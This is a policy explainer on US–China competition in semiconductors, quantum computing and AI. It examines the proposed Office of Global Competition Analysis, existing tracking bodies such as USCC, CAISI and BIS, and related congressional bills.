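# US–China competition in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI as a reason for government technology-monitoring bodies

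## Why would competition with China call for a government body to monitor technology?

In June 2023 three United States senators, the Democrats Michael Bennet and Mark Warner and the Republican Todd Young, introduced a bill to create a federal office that would compare American technology with that of other countries, China above all. Bennet's office wrote in *The Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), a short summary of the bill, that the Department of Defense compares American battleships, tanks and aircraft with those of other nations, but no federal office does the same for artificial intelligence (AI) or quantum computing. Warner, Bennet and the Republican Ben Sasse had made this claim almost word for word in June 2022, in *Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2022), which Warner's office published to promote an earlier version of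 the bill.

Both bills are part of the strategic competition between the United States and China, a long-term rivalry over military, economic and technological power, short of war. The senators proposed a technology-monitoring body, a government office that measures and reports how a country's technology compares with that of its rivals. They focused mainly on semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.

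### The three technologies

A semiconductor is a material, usually silicon, whose ability to conduct electricity engineers can control. The word also refers to the chips made from it. A factory uses light to print tiny switches, called transistors, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the disc into chips. One wafer can yield thousands of the small chips used in everyday electronics, but fewer than 80 of Nvidia's H100, a large AI chip. These figures come from the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which has advised Congress since 2000.

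Very few companies can do the hardest parts of designing and making chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple, none of which makes its own advanced chips. Three firms, two American and one German, hold 85 percent of the market for chip-design software. A government with influence over one of these companies can slow a rival's whole industry, which is why chips are so important in US policy towards China.

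Chips matter to AI because they supply compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. A computer's central processor handles many kinds of task, whereas a graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many calculations at the same time, as AI requires. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well. Training is often the part of the work that needs the most compute, especially for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

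The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote in its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) that advanced chips let the largest and most expensive AI models train at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, says that progress in AI has depended on regular doublings of compute, and that the shrinking of transistors that used to deliver those doublings has slowed.

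A country short of advanced chips is short of computing power and will struggle to train frontier models from scratch. It can partly get around this through distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the first model's ability at much lower cost. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts, and USCC staff concluded in April 2026 that the practice in effect circumvents American limits on chip sales.

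Quantum computing is somewhat separate from semiconductors and AI, since quantum computers do not run on GPUs and today's AI does not need quantum computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of the two, and a full description of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers, or about a million billion for 50 qubits. ODNI says qubits encode "exponentially more information than bits", which is true of the description but can mislead, because reading out $n$ qubits gives only $n$ ordinary bits. A quantum computer therefore has an advantage only on problems for which someone has found a procedure that makes the right answer the likely result.

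Much of the encryption that protects online payments and messages is safe only as long as factoring very large numbers stays hard, and a sufficiently capable quantum computer could make it easier. Qubits are prone to error, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. In March 2026 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) judged that no country had yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption. It listed obstacles including materials, algorithms and the number of qubits in one machine.

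All three technologies have civilian and military uses. Companies use AI models to summarise customer records and answer support requests, and according to ODNI, armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. A quantum computer that could break encryption would expose bank and hospital records as well as state secrets. The USCC's latest annual report found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to a CNBC account relayed by UA.News in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The commission explained that Chinese substitutes from Huawei and Cambricon remain inferior, the Greek daily Ta Nea reported in *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026).

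Dual use also makes chips and AI models harder to track than tanks. A defence ministry can count tanks by watching armies, but private firms hold much of the evidence about a country's chips or AI models, such as order records, the share of working chips on each wafer and the size of data centres. Intelligence agencies hold some of that evidence and civilian departments hold other parts. According to the office of Senator Michael Bennet, this separation has often left the United States unaware of its relative position, as in semiconductors and 5G mobile networks. The senators proposed bringing secret and commercial information together in one place.

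### Monitoring, regulating, funding and controlling exports

A monitoring body gathers evidence on what each country can build, compares the results and reports them to policymakers. It does not give orders to companies or hand out money. The 2022 release called this a "technology net assessment capability". A net assessment compares two rivals' strengths and weaknesses, including how each responds to the other, so it requires more than ranking countries by their patents or chip factories.

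The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is one such body, though it covers more than technology. Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor and investigate how trade with China affects national security, report every year and recommend laws, though Congress can ignore its recommendations. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from the silicon wafer to the trained model, and others on data, undersea competition and Taiwan.

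Regulation differs from monitoring because it binds companies. Ta Nea reported that in November 2026 the Trump administration was considering whether to make American businesses disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. Such a rule would be regulation, even if it also produced information. Funding changes what firms can afford. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put public money into American chip manufacturing and included parts of an earlier legislative push to counter China, according to The Washington Times (2023) in its coverage of the senators' bill.

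Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods, software or services to named countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export-control bills with bipartisan support to close what its members saw as loopholes in the existing limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

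These activities depend on measurement, which is one reason people confuse the two. BIS decides which chips fall under its rules partly by their total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the data it handles in each operation. Dividing that figure by the chip's area gives its performance density. Someone has to choose and check such numbers, but that work is separate from refusing a licence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, does measurement work. A bill from Senator Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell would give CAISI a basis in law and have it promote voluntary standards and set up testing facilities with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, from Young's office.

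Supporters do not always limit monitoring to measurement. The last of the four tasks in the senators' 2023 summary is to "determine the appropriate policy response". SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* separates the functions more carefully. Its ideal organisation would coordinate between government and industry, supply analysis and carry out plans. An agency of Congress, or an outside research centre funded by the government, could do much of the analysis but would have little power to carry out policy, which belongs to the executive branch. The think tank wanted all three functions somewhere in the system, so a body that only monitors would meet only part of its aim.

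### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put together from what they have said and written, it runs as follows.

1. Leadership in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI decides national power.
2. China is close enough to take the lead.
3. The US government cannot now see where the country stands.
4. A dedicated body would see better, and so improve policy.
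5. The gains from such a body outweigh the harm, including any push towards an arms race.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If leadership in these fields does not decide national power, measuring it precisely is much less useful. Someone who thinks China is far behind could still want the office, if only to confirm that the US is keeping its lead, but someone who thinks the government already monitors these technologies well enough has no reason to create one. Premise 4 combines the claim that a new office would produce a more accurate picture with the claim that officials would act on it, and either could be true without the other. Someone could also accept the first four premises and still oppose the office because they think a government that publicly compares itself with a rival may make the rivalry worse.

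Politicians of both parties have argued that competition with China calls for a government body to monitor technology. Bennet said in 2022 that "we have no idea where the United States stands". His office's *Bennet, Young, Warner Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023) quoted him as saying that, with better information, Congress could "make smart decisions about where to invest". Warner said the country had spent heavily on chip manufacturing but had no meaningful way to tell how its progress compared with China's.

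Specialists backed the bill in the same release. Dewey Murdick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said he knew of no part of the government with a scalable way of following science and technology at home and abroad. Ylli Bajraktari heads SCSP and was executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI. He argued that the government had created the National Security Council after the Second World War and the National Economic Council after the Cold War, and that a new kind of competition again called for a new office. According to SCSP, the United States "almost missed the strategic significance" of microelectronics, 5G and AI because nobody in government had the job of spotting such technologies.

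People who were not promoting the bill have also supported the first two premises. ODNI wrote in 2026 that leadership in emerging technologies increasingly defines global power, and that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as world leader by 2030. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to trail American ones by a safe six months in critical areas of national security such as cyber operations. Carlotta Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on ODNI's findings, judged that the United States has no meaningful advantage in quantum computing at present.

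Every premise meets some resistance, and it comes from different quarters.

- **National power.** The political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds that countries gain more from spreading a new technology through their whole economies than from being first to develop it, and the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, argues that American debate looks too narrowly at chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure.
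- **China's closeness.** For chips, the USCC's 2026 report points the other way: Chinese manufacturers still lag behind Nvidia and AMD, and the gap in available compute remains significant, mainly because of export controls.
- **The government's blindness.** The USCC has reported on China for a quarter of a century, and in 2026 ODNI gave technology its own section in the annual threat assessment, for the first time by Kozlowskyj's account.
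- **Better information, better policy.** Kozlowskyj observes that the administration was cutting federal research funding while its own intelligence agencies called AI and quantum computing central to national power. The two House chairmen recall that a congressional committee warned about the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei in 2012, that American carriers went on buying its equipment, and that Congress later had to find $5 billion to replace it.
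- **Gains against harm.** Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could itself encourage a race dynamic, in which each side speeds up or cuts precautions because it expects the other to do so. ODNI describes a related mechanism in space, where better-protected American satellites pose a security dilemma: a step that one state takes for its own safety alarms its rivals, and their response, probably new weapons and riskier strategies, leaves everyone less safe.

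## What would the proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis do?

Congress has not created the Office of Global Competition Analysis, a monitoring body that senators have proposed since 2022 in two standalone bills and two annual intelligence bills. A commission that advises Congress took up the idea in 2025.

### From 2022 to 2026

The idea for the office came partly from the American experience with 5G. Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained at a hearing in May 2022 that Huawei's rise had caught the country "flatfooted", according to AJOT, a trade journal. The journal also reported that the senators were inspired by the Pentagon's programmes for comparing American forces with foreign ones. *The American Technology Leadership Act*, a one-page summary by Bennet, Sasse and Warner of their June 2022 bill, says the office builds on two provisions from 2021,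 one for a national technology strategy and the other for a White House council on competitiveness.

The proposal made no progress as a separate bill. The Senate sent its version to a committee, and the House version ended up in a subcommittee on health, according to The Lobby News' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*. Bennet also planned to attach the office to the Intelligence Authorization Act, the yearly law that approves spending and sets rules for the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved that year's act, with the office in it, on 22 June 2022, according to the news site MeriTalk.

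The requirement was dropped in negotiations with the House. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany Division F* (2022), which explains the final law, the two chambers' intelligence committees listed the office's duties in detail but only encouraged the president to create it. They also told him to report within 180 days on whether the country needed it. President Biden signed the law on 23 December 2022, so the report was due by 21 June 2023. Bennet, Young and Warner introduced their new bill on 8 June.

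Two weeks later the Senate Intelligence Committee copied the new text almost word for word into its next annual bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). The bill also had a section expanding a yearly intelligence assessment of China's economic and technological capabilities. Congress enacted a section with the same title in the defence act for fiscal 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It again did not pass a law creating the office.

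In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that advises Congress, revived the proposal as recommendation 1.3A of its report. Its *Establish the Office of Global Competition Analysis and Include Foresight Capabilities* called the 2023 bill "an important framework" and asked Congress to adopt it with additions. Young, who co-sponsored the bill, chairs the commission, so the recommendation is partly a second attempt by the same people. Three other members of Congress, from both parties, sit on the commission.

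The 2023 bill expired in January 2025, because unfinished bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends. ProPublica's *Global Technology Leadership Act* records no action on the bill after the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Lobby News' *Global Technology Leadership Act* still labelled it "active" in April 2026. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, links the bill to its 2022 predecessor and lists no later version. In August 2026 Warner co-sponsored a smaller bill, listed in AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026*, that would require a report on China's strength in AI but would not create an office.

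### What the 2023 bill provides

The U.S. Senate's eight-page *Global Technology Leadership Act* does not mention China, AI, semiconductors or quantum computing. It refers instead to "strategic competitors" and to sectors "critical to national security and economic prosperity". This general wording would let the office take up new technologies without a new law, but it would also leave officials free to neglect the three technologies that the senators stressed in public.

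The bill gives the office seven subjects to analyse, most of them by comparison with other countries:

1. American policies that support technological competitiveness
2. the country's scientific base, including research capacity, education and the workforce
3. the path from invention to production, including supply chains, factories and access to venture capital
4. competitiveness in critical sectors, including how widely American technology is available abroad
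5. trends in critical technologies, including how fast they are changing
6. threats that arise when other countries depend on technology from America's rivals
7. threats that arise from America's own dependence on foreign technology.

The third subject was missing from the U.S. Senate's *American Technology Leadership Act of 2022*. This subject matters because a country can lead in research and still lose the industry, as the United States did in much of chip manufacturing. However, none of the seven subjects expressly covers how widely ordinary American companies use a technology, which matters most according to Jeffrey Ding.

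Three White House officials would jointly choose the office's priorities: the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's economic adviser and the national security adviser. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) had given five more officials a say, including the secretaries of defence, commerce and energy. Three officials can agree more easily than eight, but the departments that own most of the data would have less reason to think of the office as theirs.

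Outside researchers would do much of the work. The office would have to sign an agreement with a federally funded research and development centre, a university-affiliated research centre or a group of them. Non-profits, universities and companies run federally funded centres for government sponsors, as RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses do. These centres can employ specialists whom the civil service would struggle to hire, and many of their staff already have security clearances. Agencies could also lend the office employees. The 2022 bill would have let them give it money too, but the senators dropped that option in 2023.

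The office could send any executive agency a written request for information, data or reports that it considered necessary. The agency would have to comply within the limits of its own laws and policies, with due regard for protecting sensitive intelligence sources. The bill sets no deadline for replies and provides no way to settle disputes. The office could also obtain commercial data that are for sale but not public. It would ask companies, investors and academics for advice, but it could not force a company to disclose anything.

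The office would produce unclassified versions of its analyses "to the greatest extent practicable". These would go to federal agencies, but the bill does not require the office to publish them or send them to Congress. The 2022 bill had no clause calling for unclassified versions.

Before the office could start this work, the president would have to send Congress a plan for its structure, spending and coordination with other agencies. Under the bill, he would decide where to house the office and who would lead it. The bill authorises $20 million for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending. A new version of the bill would need new dates and probably a larger sum, since the 2022 figure was also $20 million and the list of subjects has grown.

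### A hypothetical request

For example, if the office existed, a White House official might ask it where the United States stands on quantum error correction, the technique used to create logical qubits.

The three White House officials would first have to make the quantum computing question a priority. The national security adviser might want it studied because of the threat to encryption, while the economic adviser might prefer a study of chip supply, where American companies have more money at stake today. If they disagreed, the bill provides no way to settle the dispute. They could compromise on a broad study of quantum computing, which would be easier to approve but might not answer the original question.

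The office would then pass the question to its research centre. Few people understand error correction well enough to judge a rival's results, and many of them work for the companies or government programmes being compared. The centre would have to find specialists without a strong interest in the answer, or at least disclose their interests. Specialists without security clearances might wait months to see classified evidence.

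The office could then request information from other agencies in writing. The Department of Energy could supply results from its national laboratories, and the intelligence agencies could supply what they know about Chinese laboratories. An agency might refuse to share a detail that would reveal how it had obtained the information, or might send a summary without the underlying data, which the researchers could not check. The office might therefore not get the access to "all information" that the bill promises, especially on secret Chinese programmes, where the most useful evidence is likely to be the best protected.

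American companies publish some error rates and plans, but they choose what to publish and want to impress investors. The office could ask for unpublished results, but a company might well decline because the answers could reach a competitor or a government customer. Buying data would help the office track investment, patents and hiring, though these are better measures of effort than of whether a company has a working machine.

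If the researchers got through all this, they could compare the error rates, the size of the machines and the pace of improvement. They would also have to consider what the gap meant, which would depend as much on American progress in changing encryption as on either country's qubits. A Chinese lead would be much more dangerous if American banks and agencies still used encryption that a quantum computer could break. Different agencies are responsible for replacing that encryption.

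Finally, the office would send the analysis to officials and, if possible, circulate an unclassified version among agencies. Congress would receive a yearly report on the office's activities, its priorities and the help each agency gave it. Senators would learn, for example, that the office had studied quantum error correction, but not necessarily what it had found. They could ask for a briefing, and the office would have good reason to give one because it would depend on Congress for its budget. Still, the bill does not guarantee Congress the information that Bennet said would guide its investments.

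Ylli Bajraktari, whose think tank supported the bill, also expected more than its text provides. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023), he described an office that would give recommendations to "the President and Congress". A short amendment could fix this by requiring a yearly report on findings, with a secret annex.

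### Independence and forecasting

American policy is the first subject on the office's list, but officials who help make that policy would choose what the office studies. An administration that had cut research funding could choose not to commission a study of whether the cuts had helped China, so it would not need to suppress an unwelcome one.

There is a good argument for letting the White House choose what the office studies. Officials are more likely to use answers to questions they have asked, and an office that studied whatever interested its staff could easily produce reports that nobody read. The 2023 bill also adds some protection that the 2022 bill lacked, by requiring the yearly report to describe the priorities. A committee could complain if a subject was missing, but it could not order a study. It might be better to reserve part of the budget for questions from Congress, so that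 the White House would remain the main customer but not control the whole agenda.

The biotechnology commission wanted Congress to make forecasting one of the office's duties. Its members thought that the government usually tries to catch up after a technology has become mainstream, and rarely spots one early enough to take the lead. The 2023 bill includes "trends and trajectories", so forecasting would fall within the office's remit, but the senators did not explicitly ask for it.

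The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed a "strategic foresight library" inside the office. Foresight here means working through several possible futures to make better decisions now. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regularly gathers experts to discuss emerging medical devices and biological medicines, then uses what it learns to prepare its regulators. According to the commission, agencies that want to do this have to start from scratch and often buy similar resources separately. The library would buy datasets and journals for all of them, keep a record of past exercises and help staff run new ones, but it would not do the research itself.

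It would also run a forecasting platform for the federal government's thousands of scientists and researchers. They might estimate the chance that a Chinese laboratory would demonstrate a certain number of logical qubits by a given date. This may be the commission's most useful addition, because the office could later compare the forecasts with events and learn whose judgement to trust. Ordinary written assessments are often too vague to score in this way. The platform would work less well on secret programmes, where most participants would lack the evidence and the outcome might stay hidden for years.

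Congress has not taken up the library as part of a new office. After the commission reported, members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would coordinate federal work on biotechnology (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*). In March 2026 the commission was still pressing Congress to pass more of its 49 recommendations, according to its *NSCEB Monthly Newsletter* (2026).

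### Two earlier offices

The proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis would combine some of the work of two earlier government offices. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied the likely effects of new technologies, and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compared the United States with its military rivals.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | Office of Net Assessment | Proposed office |
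|---|---|---|---|
| Main customer | Congress | Secretary of defence | White House and federal agencies |
| Who chose the subjects | Congressional committees and a board of members | The office's director and the secretary | Three White House officials |
| Who saw the results | Congress and, for most reports, the public | Mainly senior defence officials | Officials, with unclassified versions for agencies where practicable |
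| Dates | Created by law in 1972, closed in 1995 | Created in 1973, ordered closed in 2025 | Proposed in 2022 |

The Office of Technology Assessment published about 750 studies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each major study, the staff assembled a panel of outsiders with different interests, such as companies, academics and campaign groups, to criticise it. The reports usually set out several options for Congress and explained the consequences of each without recommending one, which made them useful to members who disagreed.

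In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy, which directly challenged President Reagan's missile-defence programme. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office refused after outside reviewers supported it. An office that took its subjects from the White House would have found it much harder to begin such a study.

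Critics complained that the Office of Technology Assessment's reports took too long, often more than a year, and repeated work by other congressional agencies. Some Republicans also resented its work on missile defence. Republicans had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and when they won control of Congress in 1994, the office was a small, easy target. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, led an attempt to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it still exists legally but has no staff.

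The Office of Net Assessment was much smaller and mostly secret. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 until 2015. His staff would choose a military competition, such as the one between American submarines and Soviet anti-submarine forces, and follow it for many years. They looked for trends and for differences in how the two sides spent money, trained and planned, then tried to identify where the United States had an advantage it could use or a problem it had overlooked. Marshall generally left policy choices to the secretary of defence.

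Counting the bombers on each side would not have shown how American bombers affected Soviet spending. The Soviet Union had very long borders and a strong fear of air attack, so it spent heavily on radar, fighter aircraft and missiles to stop them. Marshall argued that the bombers were worth keeping partly because money the Soviets spent on air defence could not pay for weapons of attack. The office also studied how warfare might change. In 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, who worked for Marshall, wrote an assessment arguing that precise weapons, sensors and computer networks could transform warfare, and the idea shaped a decade of debate in the Pentagon.

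The sponsors presented the office as a form of net assessment in 2022, but neither bill uses the term. The seven subjects call for comparisons, trends and dependencies, but not for analysis of how China would respond to an American action, which made Marshall's work distinctive. The omission is serious for semiconductors because the value of American limits on chip sales depends heavily on how fast those limits lead China to develop replacements. The office could study such responses if the White House asked, but a clause requiring it to do so would bring the bill closer to what the sponsors advertised.

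The quality of the Pentagon office's work is hard to judge from outside because much of it is secret and many of its admirers once worked there. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, complained for years that it spent money on outside studies of doubtful value and neglected proper net assessments. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure, moved its staff to other posts and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The Pentagon described this as a realignment and did not publicly criticize the office's past assessments in detail.

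The secretary of defence could close Marshall's old office with an order because it depended on him. A president would find it harder to abolish an office that Congress had created by law, so the senators' approach has an advantage over asking the White House to set one up. Congress could still close the office, as it did the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding. In its last full year, that office had a little over $20 million, about twice the sum in the 2023 bill after adjusting for inflation. The senators proposed to authorise money for only one year, so the new office would have to win support in Congress almost immediately, while relying on others for most of its work.

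## Who in the US government already tracks Chinese technology, and what is missing?

The senators said in 2022 that no federal office compared the United States with other countries in AI or quantum computing, which was very nearly true. Since then Congress and the Commerce Department have given several bodies part of the job, and one of them, CAISI, has published direct comparisons of Chinese and American AI models. But no public body compares the two countries across all three of chips, AI and quantum computing.

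| Body | What it follows | Reports to | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC | China's economy, armed forces and technology | Congress | Annual report, hearings, staff papers |
| CAISI | AI models, including Chinese ones | Commerce secretary, through its parent agency | Evaluations of particular models |
| BIS | Exports of chips, chipmaking tools and other controlled goods | Commerce secretary | Rules, lists of restricted companies, occasional surveys |
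| Intelligence agencies | Foreign capabilities of every kind | President, senior officials and congressional committees | Annual threat assessment; most other work is secret |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Rivals' AI and the Pentagon's own preparations | Defence secretary and Congress | Report to Congress due by 31 January 2027 |

### The bodies already at work

The USCC is the most independent of these bodies. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve commissioners, so a president who dislikes its conclusions cannot replace them. It also covers the widest range of subjects. In 2025 it urged Congress to set a national goal for quantum computing by 2030. But its staff is small and relies heavily on published material and testimony. The commissioners also pick new topics each year, so one report can cover Chinese chip factories in detail and the next can have no comparable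 figures.

CAISI's work is much narrower and more exact. The Commerce Department formed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to assess American and foreign AI systems, the spread of foreign models and the state of international competition. Its staff run the same tests on Chinese and American models and compare the scores. They can download and test Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help, but their access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements with the companies.

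For fiscal 2026 Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $10 million to evaluate Chinese models and estimate how far they trail American ones. That is half of what the senators wanted for the whole Office of Global Competition Analysis, and it covers only AI. CAISI can measure how well a model performs, but its tests don't show which chips the developer used or how many more the developer can get.

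By early December 2026, Congress had not settled spending for fiscal 2027, which began in October, and existing funding was due to run out after 11 December. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026), negotiators were discussing a stopgap of about three months, into late March. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's spending and holds back new projects, so CAISI could probably keep testing Chinese models but would find it hard to take on more work.

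BIS knows more about legal sales of advanced chips to China than anyone else in government, because exporters must apply to it for licences. It can also require American companies to answer surveys about their supply chains, a power that the proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis would lack. In 2024 it used a survey to find out how many older-generation chips American companies were buying from Chinese factories, which no intelligence agency could have learned by watching China. About two-thirds of the products covered contained such chips, and around half of the companies did not know where their chips came from.

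However, BIS rarely shares what it learns from licences. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tencent had approval for 150,000 of them and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies, though the listings may have come after the approvals, and none of the chips had shipped as of May. Congress learned the scale of the approvals from a committee chairman, not from a regular report.

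BIS is also short of specialists. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills in August 2026, one of which would let BIS recruit up to 25 experts from outside the civil service for terms of up to five years, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

The intelligence agencies can see some of what Chinese companies and laboratories hide. Congress has required them to assess China's economic and technological capabilities every year, and the Pentagon sends Congress an annual report on China's armed forces and publishes an unclassified version. The public versions give conclusions with little of the evidence. An outsider who reads that no country has built a quantum computer able to break encryption cannot tell how confident the analysts are about secret Chinese programmes.

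The newest body is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, with the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. About half of its work concerns the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI. For the rest, members must assess how adversaries' AI technology, operations and military doctrine may develop, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and suggest ways to counter the threats. The law does not name China, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence acts, think China is the likely focus.

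They also doubt that the committee will achieve much unless Congress keeps pressing it. It has no staff or budget of its own. Its members need to meet only once every three months, so they may meet three or four times before the report is due, and they could easily send subordinates. As of 30 June 2026 there was no public evidence that the committee existed, though the Pentagon had no duty to announce it. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on it within 60 days, and suggested a focus on competition with China. The committee will close on 31 December 2027, so it cannot follow a rival over many years as Andrew Marshall's office did.

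An older source also counts against Bennet's remark that the country had no idea where it stood. Every two years the National Science Board publishes *Science and Engineering Indicators*, which compares countries' research spending, scientific papers, patents and high-technology manufacturing. It has recorded China's rise in research for many years, so members of Congress could have learned the general trend from it. Its categories are too broad, though, to show whether a Chinese factory can make a competitive AI chip.

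### Bills that would require new reports

The simplest proposal is to require departments to report what they know. In November 2025, Representative James Moylan of Guam and two colleagues introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (H.R. 6275; U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would require the commerce secretary to send two committees a report on China's AI within 180 days, then annually for three years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 47–0 in January 2026.

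The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act*, which Husted and Warner introduced in August, adds the secretary of state as a joint author and increases the number of committees receiving the report to seven. It would require sixteen assessments. For chip factories, the secretaries would have to estimate monthly output and yield, the share of chips that work. They would identify how much computing power the five most capable Chinese organisations have and where their chips came from. They would also estimate the number of American chips smuggled into China and those chips' share of the country's computing power.

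The secretaries would also have to cover subjects beyond military uses of AI. They would describe how the Chinese government monitors its own AI developers, including any rules that make them disclose information or hand over models, and Chinese efforts to prevent people from losing control of autonomous AI systems.

The secretaries would have to compare Chinese figures with those of the United States and its partners where it makes sense, which would show America's position better than a description of China alone. The unclassified part would have to cover how many AI chips leading Chinese companies had made in the past year, how many they were likely to make in the next, and how far Chinese AI technology had spread abroad. The bill does not require the departments to publish the report, but the unclassified part would probably become public soon after seven committees received it.

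The list of subjects may be too ambitious. For each important Chinese model, the secretaries would have to report how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model handles) it had processed worldwide. For an open-weight model nobody has that number, because users can run it on their own machines without telling anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found in November 2026 that even within the United States, much use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. With only 180 days for the first report, officials might fill many of the sixteen parts with guesses or old material.

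A more serious problem is that the commerce secretary would help judge how well export controls are working, although his own department runs them. An official who had approved large sales to China would have little reason to conclude that the sales had helped China catch up. Congress could give that question to the USCC or to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, and leave the rest of the report to the departments that hold the data.

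Another bill, the China Advanced Technology Monitoring Act (H.R. 5287), covers only chipmaking and would give the work to the defence secretary. According to Congress Docket's summary of the bill, *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China*, the Pentagon would report each year on China's progress in chip design, materials, equipment, software and packaging, and on what its industrial policies had achieved. The report would include older types of chip, which the AI bill largely leaves out. Cars, machinery and many weapons use these chips.

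The Pentagon would have to post an unclassified version of the report on a public website. It would also assess whether export controls still work, although it is less directly involved in export-control decisions than the Commerce Department, and its role includes reviewing licence applications. The bill's deadline for the first report, 1 May 2026, has passed, so Congress would have to change it before passing the bill.

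### A permanent Pentagon unit

Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina wanted a permanent team as well as a report, and in June 2026 he filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer set up an "analytical cell" to track the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields.

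The cell would work with the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and produce a secret assessment at least once a year. It would keep a secret database of Chinese military AI programmes, including their leading people, their suppliers and when they might succeed. Its staff would also look for vulnerabilities in rivals' AI systems. Of the current proposals, this is the closest to Marshall's way of working.

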